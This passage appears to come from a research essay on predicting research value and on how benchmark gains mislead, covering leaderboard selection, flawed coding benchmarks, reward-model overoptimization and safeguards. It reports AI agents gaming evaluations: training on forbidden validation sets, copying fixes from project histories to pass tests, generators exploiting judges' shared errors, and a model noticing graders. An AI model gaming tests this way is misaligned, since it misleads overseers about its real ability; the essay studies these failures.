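| Variants tried | Average score of the best | Its accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
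| 1 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 80% |
| 20 | 82.4% | 80% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 80% |

With 20 variants, the agent records a gain of 2.4 points that disappears on new questions. This is regressional Goodhart, but the error comes from luck rather than fashion. The table's figures are for variants that make independent mistakes, so any two would differ on 32% of the questions. Variants of one program usually agree more often than that. If they differed on only 8%, the false gain would be half as large.

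If lucky scores are equally likely for every kind of change, they make a predictor less accurate but don't bias it towards any of them. The problem is worse when some kinds of change get more attempts than others. A method with many adjustable settings gives the agent more chances of a lucky score, so the predictor can learn to prefer such methods.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), which presents an 899-question test, warns that gaps of less than about two points between models are not statistically reliable. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a half-point gap would take 16 times as many questions, or over 14,000.

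Companies can also select lucky scores on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two unnamed chatbots' answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could privately test many variants and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in one month, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models.

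Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap. They do, but since the copies were identical, the overlap only confirms that luck can move a model past several competitors. The margins imply a standard error of about 11 points. With an error that large, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

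LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, estimates a smaller advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also argues that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. LMArena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release (LMArena, 2025). Both sides have an interest in this dispute, since several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

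Singh and colleagues also simulated larger gains, reported as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than the 11 that luck would produce, so most of the gain would come from variants that visitors actually preferred. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps a company find its best model. That is reasonable if visitors' votes measure what the company should be trying to improve.

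### Tests that reward the wrong thing

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised for human preference. LMArena then added the version that anyone can download to the leaderboard.

Customising a model for one test may do little for its other abilities. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts designed to mimic the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain would be the same with human voters. A predictor trained on ArenaHard scores would still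 learn to recommend more Chatbot Arena data.

Benchmarks that test computer code can also be flawed, though they seem more objective than votes. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's review of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138.

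In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details specific to one solution. In one problem, a diagram tool has to read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data it expects). The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so a correct solution fails if its author chose another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two others.

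The 59.4% is a share of the problems OpenAI audited, which were only those that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Because of this selection, the audit could easily have missed tests that accept wrong solutions, since o3 would probably have passed those consistently.

A flawed problem can change the ranking of models if some pass it for the wrong reason, such as having seen the answer in training, but not if they all fail it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the problem description, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had risen over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memorization doesn't necessarily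 explain the whole rise, because earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents with a final human check identified 27.4% as broken, and another review by software engineers identified 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

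The best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones (10.3% of all tasks). Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. But in OpenAI's two reviews, this was the main fault in only 4.1% and 9.4% of all tasks, so the model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions.

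They may have guessed well or already known the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

Suppose an agent is choosing between two changes to a coding program. The first would help the program properly solve 20 more of a benchmark's 500 problems, raising its score by four points. The second would let it search the project's history for the original fix and so pass the tests on 25 more problems, raising its score by five points. A predictor that forecasts both gains perfectly will recommend the second change even though the first is better, while a less accurate predictor might recommend the first because of a forecasting error.

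### Comparisons that the new method usually wins

Published gains are also biased because most papers report a new method that won, and the authors may have spent more time tuning it than the older method they compare it with. In the example of equally good variants, authors who tried 100 settings for their own method and five for the older one would report an advantage of 1.7 points. This error always favours the new method, so collecting more papers would not cancel it out.

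Wen and colleagues take both methods in each pair from the same paper. If the paper's own method won 80% of such comparisons, a predictor could be right 80% of the time just by recognising which method was new. Removing names and results from the descriptions makes this harder, but the new method may still have a more detailed description or fit the problem more closely. Wen and colleagues' predictor was noticeably more accurate when the method more tailored to a specific problem won. We would expect this if the predictor partly relied on recognising new methods, though tailored methods may also work better.

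Mule and colleagues compare results from different papers on the same leaderboard. This often avoids the problem, because each method's score may come from its own authors. But some scores came from later papers that reran an older method. In those cases, Mule and colleagues paired the original paper's description with the later paper's score. If the later authors ran the method badly, the predictor would learn that a good idea had failed.

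Mule and colleagues combine different benchmarks by rescaling each one's results so that the worst entry scores zero and the best scores one. They then sort the pairs by score gap. On the pairs with the largest gaps, their models preferred newer methods. They attribute this preference to an imbalance in the data and to newer ideas often being stronger. They also acknowledge that their labels may inherit errors from the leaderboards. A newer method gets the same label whether it wins because it is a better idea or because it uses a stronger pretrained model.

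The experimental records that Wang and colleagues give their predictor avoid much of this bias because they come from real runs in a fixed environment and include failures. They can still contain scores that are high by luck, and the gains are only as meaningful as the environment's test.

### What happens around a clean metric

TasteVal, in which models design experiments for a separate coding agent to run, avoids many of these faults. Jaffe and Sherburn keep its tasks unpublished and hide the final test scores, and they designed the scoring to have little noise. The results therefore give some idea of how models behave when the metric is good.

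Some submissions still broke the rules. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every submission, and they themselves checked the ones it flagged. Training on the validation set, which every task forbids, accounted for 33% of the invalid submissions. This raises the validation score without a matching gain on new data, so a predictor trained on validation scores would learn to rate it highly.

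The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting. Each of these models made at most 48 attempts, so the true rate for any one of them could still be about 6%. The auditor flagged 4% of Opus 5's runs at a medium setting. Jaffe and Sherburn credit their careful prompts and task design for part of the low rate. They also checked 16 Fable 5.1 runs for awareness of being tested. In about half of them, the model mentioned a grader or verifier and usually followed the stricter reading of the rules when in doubt. It might be less careful when it doesn't expect to be checked.

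Models were much less efficient when the metric was hidden. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the validation set and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5's compute multiplier, which compares its use of computing time with the best human expert's, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 (49% of its original value), and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057 (40%). With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.

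Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and its tests often predicted the final score poorly. The experts had not worked without the metric, so the drop doesn't show that people would cope better. The drop does suggest that a record of successful experiments with a clear score is a poor guide to how well an agent would do without one.

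Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model with web access classify 540 official submissions by how much they departed from published work. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined published components, and some changed a component's structure. None introduced a structural component absent from the literature, and a search of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs found none either.

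The human experts' submissions didn't contain a new component either: 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined components and 8% modified a component. The lack of invention may be due as much to the 40-hour limit and the fixed score as to the models. Combinations were the most common type in every group of runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5, so tuning alone wasn't the best way to raise the score. But a predictor trained on these records would have no example of a new component succeeding, so it would have little basis for recommending one.

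### Do rankings hold up on new tests?

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that models that do better on one test usually do better on the next. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for about a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested a wide range of old and new models on the new sets.

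When Recht and colleagues tested existing models on new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each additional point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 additional points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that repeated use of the old tests probably did not cause the drop.

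The slope of 1.7 overstates the progress on CIFAR-10, because a harder test leaves more room to improve. Between an older method called random features and the strongest model, the error rate fell from 14.4% to 1.6% on the old test, a factor of nine. On the new test it fell from 26.9% to 4.5%, a factor of six, so most of the progress was still real.

Newer studies also find agreement. *SHELF* (2026) compares 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The models' ranking on its artificial library records was much like their rankings on two collections of real records. The paper set its standard for agreement before running three of the four versions of the task, and all four met it.

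The other two studies use Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, the share in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which can be compared with pairwise accuracy. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) ranked 29 language models on exams written in several languages and on translations of MMLU, a general-knowledge test in English. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) altered the texts in existing tests, for example by changing their length or style, and ranked embedding models again.

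| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Three exams in other languages and translated MMLU | 0.87 to 0.89 | about 94% |
| Questions about Sweden and translated MMLU | 0.51 | about 76% |
| HTEB, English texts before and after changes | 0.555 | about 78% |
| HTEB, multilingual texts before and after changes | 0.761 | about 88% |

The set of questions about Sweden had only 224 items, so noise may explain some of its disagreement. Noise is a less likely explanation for HTEB, where repeated runs of the same alteration agreed with one another better than with the original test. A ranking can therefore hold up on a similar exam but change considerably when the content or wording changes.

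High agreement between two test sets across many models is also easier to achieve than agreement about small improvements. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original test, so in most pairs one model was clearly better. But the top model, at 82.9%, dropped to third on the new test, and the fourth-ranked model, at 82.5%, moved up to first. Research agents usually choose between candidates whose scores are that close.

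Testing a model on new questions can't reveal a flaw in how the questions are written if the new ones are written the same way. SWE-bench Pro had new tasks, but they also came from the history of software projects, and OpenAI found many of the same flaws in them. A model that was good at guessing unstated requirements would have had an advantage on both benchmarks.

### When a benchmark gain is a fair label

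A benchmark gain is a fair label when it is too large to be luck, holds up on new data, and comes from an improvement in the ability the test is supposed to measure. The more variants the agent tries, the larger a gain must be to meet the first condition. In the example with 1,000 questions, luck would lift the best of 20 equally good variants by more than 3.5 points about one time in 20. If the agent retested only the winner on 1,000 new questions, luck would produce a gain of more than 2.1 points equally rarely. The label should then be the score on the new questions, because the original score includes the luck that made that variant the winner.

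When the label compares two methods, both need similar tuning and computing time. Otherwise it partly records how much effort each one received.

The last condition requires someone to check how the winning program earned its points, which is easier for some tests than others. A measure of how well a model predicts unseen text has no hidden requirements, so the main check is whether the text really was unseen. For a coding test, reviewers need to read both the solutions that passed and those that failed. A gain from copied fixes or a guessed function name should not count as a success in the predictor's training data, even if it appears again on every new set of questions.

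## Which safeguards limit the damage?

Damage can come from optimizing a predictor's score too hard, from a predictor that forecasts its label badly, or from a label that is a poor measure of research value. The best-tested safeguards address the first two problems. The third is harder to fix, because a safeguard that relies on the same label has the same fault.

### Limiting how hard the score is optimized

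The usual limit in reinforcement learning is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = score − β × log(p/p₀)

Here p is the generator's current probability of producing an idea, p₀ is the probability before training, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training makes an idea 20 times as likely, ln(p/p₀) is about 3, so the penalty is 0.03 points when β is 0.01 and 0.6 points when β is 0.2.

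In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) treated a large model's "gold" score as the truth, as Gao and colleagues had, but made a random quarter of the training labels wrong. A KL penalty with a weight (β) of 0.2 kept the gold score from falling, but the generator also improved much less. Gao and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such a penalty.

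Kale and colleagues trained their idea generator with a β of 0.01 and a single pass through the data. They compared the finished generator only with versions from before reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether stopping training halfway would have given better ideas.

Early stopping works if the laboratory can tell when to stop. To find out, it could carry out ten ideas from each of several stages of training and stop when the results get worse. At the 103 hours per project that Si and colleagues recorded, each check would take about 1,030 hours. The difference between two averages of ten has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, so the laboratory would notice only a large decline. If the ideas could be tested in short machine-learning experiments, each check could include many more of them.

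People who use a predictor to pick ideas can limit the damage by choosing from fewer candidates. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that if the errors have light tails and a variance of at most v, the winner's score among K candidates overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any error that all the candidates share. Cutting the pool from 256 to 16 halves log K, which lowers this limit by only 29%. Small pools matter more when errors have heavy tails, where the formula doesn't hold. The formula may also fail if a generator adjusts its proposals after seeing earlier scores, because it may move towards ideas with larger errors.

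### Asking several predictors

An ensemble is a group of predictors that score the same idea. It protects against the mistakes of any one member, and disagreement between members gives some warning that a score is unreliable. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores. This invented example has two ideas and five predictors:

| Idea | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
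|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.8 |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 6, 10 | 6.4 | 4 | 4.5 |

Idea B has the higher average because one predictor gave it a 10. The other two methods prefer A.

When Coste and colleagues picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither of these cautious methods led to overoptimization, but plain averaging did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small drift penalty. A penalty weight (β) of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, and it did not notably reduce performance.

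These results are encouraging, but the wrong labels in the experiment were random. If citations favour popular topics, their errors are systematic, and five predictors trained on them will probably all learn the same preference. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles did not eliminate the exploitation of reward models, because their members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

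Afrin and Shihab's analysis shows how much shared errors matter. If J predictors have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent predictors would:

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, five predictors are worth about 1.5 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.66, and adding more can't raise that above 1.67.

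Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the predictors share. If every predictor gives an idea two extra points because it mentions a fashionable method, they agree perfectly, and their scores look the same as if the idea were two points better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence.

During training, a generator can learn to exploit errors that its judges share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models judged a generator's answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the judges' combined score kept rising. The generator had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed even though the answers were wrong.

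Penalising disagreement among predictors could add to the bias against novel research, because predictors are likely to disagree most about ideas unlike those in their training data. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that such a penalty removed overoptimization in a text-summarising task, but suggests that it may keep a generator away from unfamiliar outputs, whether good or bad.

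### Removing shortcuts from the data

Kale and colleagues trained their reward model and generator on separate samples of about 50,000 papers each. If both had trained on the same papers, the generator could have reproduced a highly cited paper's idea when given its goal, and the reward model could have returned the memorized label without evaluating the idea.

Separate samples can't correct a biased label, because both samples come from the same citation record. If papers on popular topics get extra citations, the reward model learns to favor those topics from its own sample and applies that preference to goals outside that sample. Testing it on a third sample wouldn't expose the problem either, since popular topics would have extra citations there too.

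Kale and colleagues' comparisons suggest that a predictor can infer a lot about citations from the research goal alone. They trained simple models that use only the words in a text. The best one had a rank correlation with the citation classes of 0.51 when given only the goal and 0.55 when also given the idea. Their reward model reached 0.76 with both. Some of that advantage may come from judging ideas better, but some may come from extracting more information from the goal, and they don't report how the reward model performs when given only the goal.

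Comparing ideas under the same research goal removes part of the effect of popularity on their scores. Suppose a popular goal adds two points to every idea's score, so that four ideas that would have scored 1, 2, 2 and 3 score 3, 4, 4 and 5. GRPO compares each idea only with its group's average, so the two points cancel out. But the generator can still add a fashionable method to one idea, which raises that idea's score relative to the others and doesn't cancel out. The comparison also doesn't help a funder choose between goals.

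Removing the results from the text addresses a different shortcut, getting rewarded for inventing successes. Kale and colleagues chose the instructions for this filter by trying seven versions on 15 papers, a small test for a step they then applied to 100,000.

The same filter should process the generator's ideas before the reward model scores them. Otherwise the reward model may score an idea higher because its description includes a claim of "state-of-the-art performance", as one of Kale and colleagues' samples does. Even a perfect filter leaves some hindsight in the training data, because a published method is usually the version that worked after the authors' other attempts failed.

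### Using labels with different faults

Citation counts are higher for popular topics, review scores may be higher for clear writing, and benchmark gains partly reflect luck and flaws in the test. Combining these three labels helps to the extent that their errors are unrelated. In the earlier model, where a score is the sum of merit and fashion, a single label has a correlation of 0.71 with merit. The average of three such labels has a correlation of 0.87 if their errors are independent, but 0.77 if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

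Some overlap is likely, because clear writing may influence both reviewers and later citations. Afrin and Shihab recommend checking predictors against two outside measures that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge. With only one outside measure, its noise cannot be distinguished from an error that all the predictors share. For research ideas, the two measures could be another team's attempt to repeat the result and a panel that reads the finished work.

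Reporting the scores separately is safer than giving only their average, since a high citation forecast with a low replication forecast is a useful warning. Requiring a high score on every label would make exploitation harder, but it would also reject valuable ideas that reviewers dislike. None of the generators described earlier learned from more than one kind of recorded outcome, so there is little evidence yet about how well using several scores works in training.

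### Sixteen by score and four at random

An agent that runs only its highest-scoring ideas never finds out whether the ones it rejected would have worked. If it has 200 ideas and can run 20 experiments, it can check by running the 16 ideas with the highest scores and four picked at random from the other 184.

The 16 chosen experiments can show that the predictor overrates some ideas, but not that it underrates a kind of idea that never gets a high score. They also give a poor estimate of the predictor's accuracy, because the chosen ideas have similar scores. Those scores may barely predict which of the 16 does best, even if the predictor separates them well from the other 184.

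If one of the four random picks succeeds, the best estimate is that 46 of the 184 unchosen ideas would have succeeded, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 148. Four results are too few to act on, so the agent should combine results from several rounds. After five rounds it would have 20 random results. If five succeeded, the 95% interval for the success rate would be 9% to 49%, which is enough to show that the predictor is rejecting some good ideas. The agent could then look for what those ideas have in common and add them to the predictor's training data.

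Choosing a few ideas at random does little harm if the agent only needs one good result. In the merit and fashion model with bell curves, replacing the ideas ranked 17th to 20th with random ones lowers the merit of the best idea found by less than 1%, provided the experiments measure merit exactly. The best idea is seldom among those four. The harm is greater if every project has to be useful, because a random pick averages about one standard deviation less merit than the idea it replaces.

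Some research funders already allocate money partly by chance. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme gives grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for risky projects. Its board screens anonymous applications, a jury decides which are good enough to fund, and a partly random process makes the final choice. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre describes an evaluation of the programme by the consultancy Technopolis. Applicants' past citations mattered less to the programme's decisions than to decisions on the fund's conventional grants, and signs of novelty and interdisciplinary work mattered more. The citation outcomes of the funded projects also varied more. About a quarter of grant holders said their projects had failed to meet their original objectives, though most did not report difficulty publishing.

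This is some evidence that a lottery can reduce the influence of past success, but the programme also hides applicants' names and asks for risky ideas. A random draw can't favour novel proposals over others in the same pool, so the shift towards novelty must come from who applied, what the jury approved, or the lack of a final ranking that would have counted against unusual work. A wider spread of citations also doesn't mean the average project was better.

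Lotteries make it easier to measure the effects of funding. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began choosing at random among shortlisted applicants in 2013. This allowed Barnett, Blakely and colleagues to compare the output of winners and losers as in a clinical trial, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. But they followed only 88 researchers, for an average of 3.8 years, which is a short time to see a breakthrough. Since 2022, the British Academy has chosen at random among small-grant applications that meet its quality threshold, partly to reduce assessors' work and the effect of unconscious bias.

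All three funders reject weak applications before the draw. Their lotteries can therefore test whether ranking the acceptable applications is worthwhile, but not whether the threshold excludes good ones. The agent's four random experiments are drawn from everything the predictor rejected, so they can test whether it excludes good experiments.

### Feeding real outcomes back

Real outcomes are the strongest safeguard against a predictor that forecasts its label badly, because they supply outside evidence that an ensemble lacks. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) trained a model on the results of running machine-learning programs, which raised its accuracy at picking the better of two programs from 54.5% to 79.4%. On pairs in which both programs were new to the model, accuracy rose about 23 points to 71.5%, so it had learned more than the results of particular programs.

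In the simulation mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues tested whether such records help an agent find better experiments over eight rounds. Each round offered 16 new changes to a small language model's training recipe, and the predictor chose three to run from all those it had not yet tried, for a total of 24 out of 128. They repeated the test five times, with different samples from the same 231 candidates, and averaged the best gain found. Starting with 244 records from the same environment raised that average by 15.8% compared with starting from none, and starting with 244 from four other environments raised it by 11.6%.

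The 15.8% measures only the value of earlier records, because all three versions received the results of their own choices after each round. Wang and colleagues would need a version without this feedback to measure its value.

The budget of 24 also excludes the experiments that produced the records. At the environment's average of about 18 hours of processor time each, the 244 records took roughly 4,400 hours, compared with 430 for the 24 choices. A laboratory without records could have used those 4,400 hours to run all 128 candidates and find the best one. The records save processor time only if the laboratory already has them or can reuse them many times. The result for other environments is therefore promising, although all of them also involved training small language models from scratch.

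Some of the best gain may also be due to luck, because each record comes from a single run. Rerunning each version's winner several times would show how much of its gain was real.

Real outcomes can also correct a reward model while a generator trains. Yang and colleagues' method does this by actually running about a tenth of the groups of experiments. They tested their agents on data-science competitions not used in training. The table gives a 9-billion-parameter agent's average leaderboard percentile on two collections of these competitions.

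| Source of rewards | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Forecasts only | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Forecasts and a tenth real results, uncorrected | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Forecasts and a tenth real results, corrected | 21.6 | 32.8 |
| Real results only | 18.8 | 31.2 |

Adding real results without correcting the forecasts helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from using the real results to correct the forecasts and to decide how much weight to give them. The corrected version took 349 hours of processor time, compared with 1,174 for real results only. Its small lead over real results only could partly be chance, but it did no worse with far fewer experiments.

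The correction replaces each forecast with the typical real score of experiments that had similar forecasts, and it never reverses the order of two forecasts. Two experiments with the same forecast always get the same corrected score, so if the predictor overrates one kind of experiment, the correction can't lower the scores of only that kind, and the real runs have to counteract the error directly.

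Yang and colleagues give real runs more weight as the forecasts get worse:

weight of a real group = 1 + (current squared error)/(squared error after warm-up)

A forecast group has a weight of 1. Just after the warm-up phase, a group with real results has a weight of 2, so the tenth of groups with real results supplies about 18% of the total weight. These groups would supply half only if the squared error grew to eight times its earlier value. A moderate error could therefore keep influencing the agent for some time.

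Feeding real outcomes back to a predictor improves its forecasts of the metric, but doesn't correct flaws in the metric itself. For example, the coding agent described earlier can raise its benchmark score by looking up the original fixes in a project's history. Every real run confirms that this raises the score, so the predictor recommends it with more confidence after each round. More experiments, random picks and a larger ensemble would all lead to the same recommendation. Somebody has to notice how the agent got its score and record a different outcome, such as its success on problems with no fix to find. People also have to decide which outcomes are worth recording, because feedback on a fixed metric can't settle that.

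### Designing a sound prospective test

A prospective test would show whether a predictor finds better research than its users would find without it. The test should use ideas like those the predictor will judge, so published papers are a poor substitute if the predictor will score a generator's proposals. Researchers might collect 300 ideas from several topics, remove any claims about results, and have the predictor score all of them.

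Before any work starts, the people testing a predictor should give an outside party its scores, its exact version, the outcome that will decide the test, and the planned analysis. They should also record forecasts from experts and from a simple model that uses only each topic's growth. Without these comparisons, a good result might show only that the ideas were easy to sort or that the predictor recognised popular topics.

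The researchers would then carry out the 60 ideas with the highest scores and 60 chosen at random from the other 240. They need the second group to find out whether lower-scoring ideas succeed as often. All 120 projects should have the same budget, and the people doing the work and judging it should not know the scores. The analysis should include every project, even those that fail or run out of money, because leaving out failures would make the comparison misleading.

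The main outcome should differ from the label used to train the predictor. For a predictor of benchmark gains, the main outcome could be the gain on new data over several runs, with a check of how each program achieved it. For a citation predictor, it could be blind reviews of the finished work and other teams' attempts to repeat the main result. Citations could be a secondary outcome if the predictor's scores stay secret until the researchers have counted the citations.

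The test has to be large enough to detect a useful but imperfect predictor. If the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, the top fifth of ideas will average about 0.53 standard deviations better than the rest. With 60 projects in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The 120 projects would take about 12,400 hours of work at Si and colleagues' average time per project, or about 7,800 hours of processor time if they were machine-learning experiments like those in Wang and colleagues' records.

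Passing the test would justify using the predictor to choose among similar ideas. If developers then trained a generator on the predictor's scores, they would need to repeat the test on that generator's ideas, because training would have favoured ideas the predictor overrates.

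## Can a predictor choose research directions and remain a bounded tool?

A predictor can rank ideas by how well they serve an aim, but somebody still has to choose the aim. In the experiment-selection studies described earlier, people picked the question before a model forecast anything. Some developers now want models to suggest the questions too. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026), Donal Khosrowi distinguishes execution-level tasks from agenda-setting tasks. AlphaFold does an execution-level task, because people had already decided that protein structures were worth knowing. A system that recommends which discoveries to pursue does an agenda-setting task.

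### What a loop adds

On its own, a predictor is a function that takes a description of an experiment and returns a number or a choice. It doesn't run the experiment or look for another one.

Suppose a developer puts the predictor inside a program that asks a generator for 50 ideas, scores them, runs the best three, updates both models with the results and starts again. This program spends money and chooses what to try next based on what has worked so far. Over many rounds it moves towards ideas that score well, much as a person with that goal would. This behaviour comes from the instruction to run the best ideas and repeat. The program would still run experiments if the developer replaced the predictor with a random number generator. Deleting the loop would stop the experiments but leave a predictor that could still score any description it was given.

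A predictor therefore doesn't become an agent merely because a generator optimizes against it or because developers retrain it on recorded outcomes. Its status would be less clear if developers rewarded it for accuracy over many future rounds that its own scores affect. A high score can bring an idea the funding it needs to succeed, so training could favour scores that cause the outcomes they predict. Scientific Judge and the other citation predictors described earlier learned from existing citation records, which their scores couldn't affect.

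### Who can notice a wrong objective

Suppose a funder has 200 proposals and enough money for 20. It could have a person read the predictor's ranking and decide, let software fund the top 20, or train a generator on the predictor's scores and fund the proposals it writes. People choose the objective in all three cases, but their chances of noticing a bad choice differ.

A person who reads the ranking can depart from the predictor's objective on individual proposals. For example, if the top ten all use the same popular method, the reader can skip some of them. This only works if the reader is willing to overrule the ranking. A busy reader who always accepts it lets the software decide, regardless of the funder's rules. The funder could check for this by having readers judge some proposals before they see the scores.

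When software funds the top 20 proposals, people set the objective once, by choosing the label and writing the funding rule. Nobody checks whether the label suits a particular proposal. Scientists may discover that their funded project is pointless, and rejected applicants may complain, but they would complain about a good rule too. To find out whether the rule is wrong, somebody has to compare finished projects with some that the software rejected.

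The research agent that Foster and colleagues built works this way on a small scale. The predictor compares 15 draft programs in a tournament, and the agent runs the winner. Each run produces a benchmark score, so the developers can soon tell if the forecasts are poor, but they would need evidence beyond the score to tell whether the benchmark itself is poor.

Training a generator on the predictor's scores makes a bad objective harder to notice, because the scores shape the ideas before anybody reads them. Suppose the predictor overrates a method that 20 of the original 200 proposals use. A reader who found 15 of those 20 at the top of the ranking would suspect a problem. After training, perhaps 190 of the generator's 200 proposals use the method, so the top of the ranking looks much like the rest. Readers can't compare these proposals with the better ones that the generator no longer writes.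 The developers see only that scores have gone up, unless they carry out some of the ideas or get ideas from another source.

### Predictions that steer research

Khosrowi raises four concerns about systems that predict discoveries and recommend what to pursue. One is that these systems can change the course of research while their developers describe them as only forecasting it. This is the performativity discussed in the section on fashionable topics. Khosrowi lists five possible effects, illustrated here with invented numbers for a field that carries out 100 projects a year.

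| Effect | Without the system | With the system | Projects | Worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Pursued | Pursued sooner | 70 | 30 |
| Expansion | Not pursued | Pursued | 15 | 15 |
| Misdirection | Not pursued | Pursued | 15 | 0 |
| Foreclosure | Pursued | Not pursued | 10 | 10 |
| Prevention | Pursued | Not pursued | 20 | 0 |

With the system, the field carries out 45 worthwhile projects instead of 40. The field also loses ten good projects, which nobody can identify because they were never carried out.

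If the system recommended these 100 projects and researchers followed its advice, its forecast of what the field would study would be perfect, even if all 30 new projects were worthless. Khosrowi therefore treats accuracy on past research, which the system can't have influenced, as better evidence of forecasting skill than accuracy after researchers start following its advice. He adds that some researchers may avoid a recommended topic to escape competition, so even the direction of the system's influence is uncertain.

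Human panels also steer research, and nobody knows which discoveries they have prevented, so the same uncertainty about a predictor is no reason to prefer a panel. Researchers could measure the predictor's effect by giving it to a random half of the research groups in a field and comparing what the two halves study. This would be easier than testing a panel, because every group can use an identical copy of the software. The groups would talk to one another, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Khosrowi asks for experiments and simulations of this kind, so his concern is mainly a reason to test such systems before many people rely on them.

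### Likely, interesting and worthwhile

Khosrowi also objects that developers often don't know what their systems are predicting. Suppose a system forecasts whether future papers will connect a certain material with a certain property. The answer depends partly on whether the connection makes scientific sense, but also on who has funding and whether experts on the material know experts on the property. If these experts have never met, the system should forecast that such papers are unlikely. That forecast may be correct, but it isn't a reason to leave the connection unexplored.

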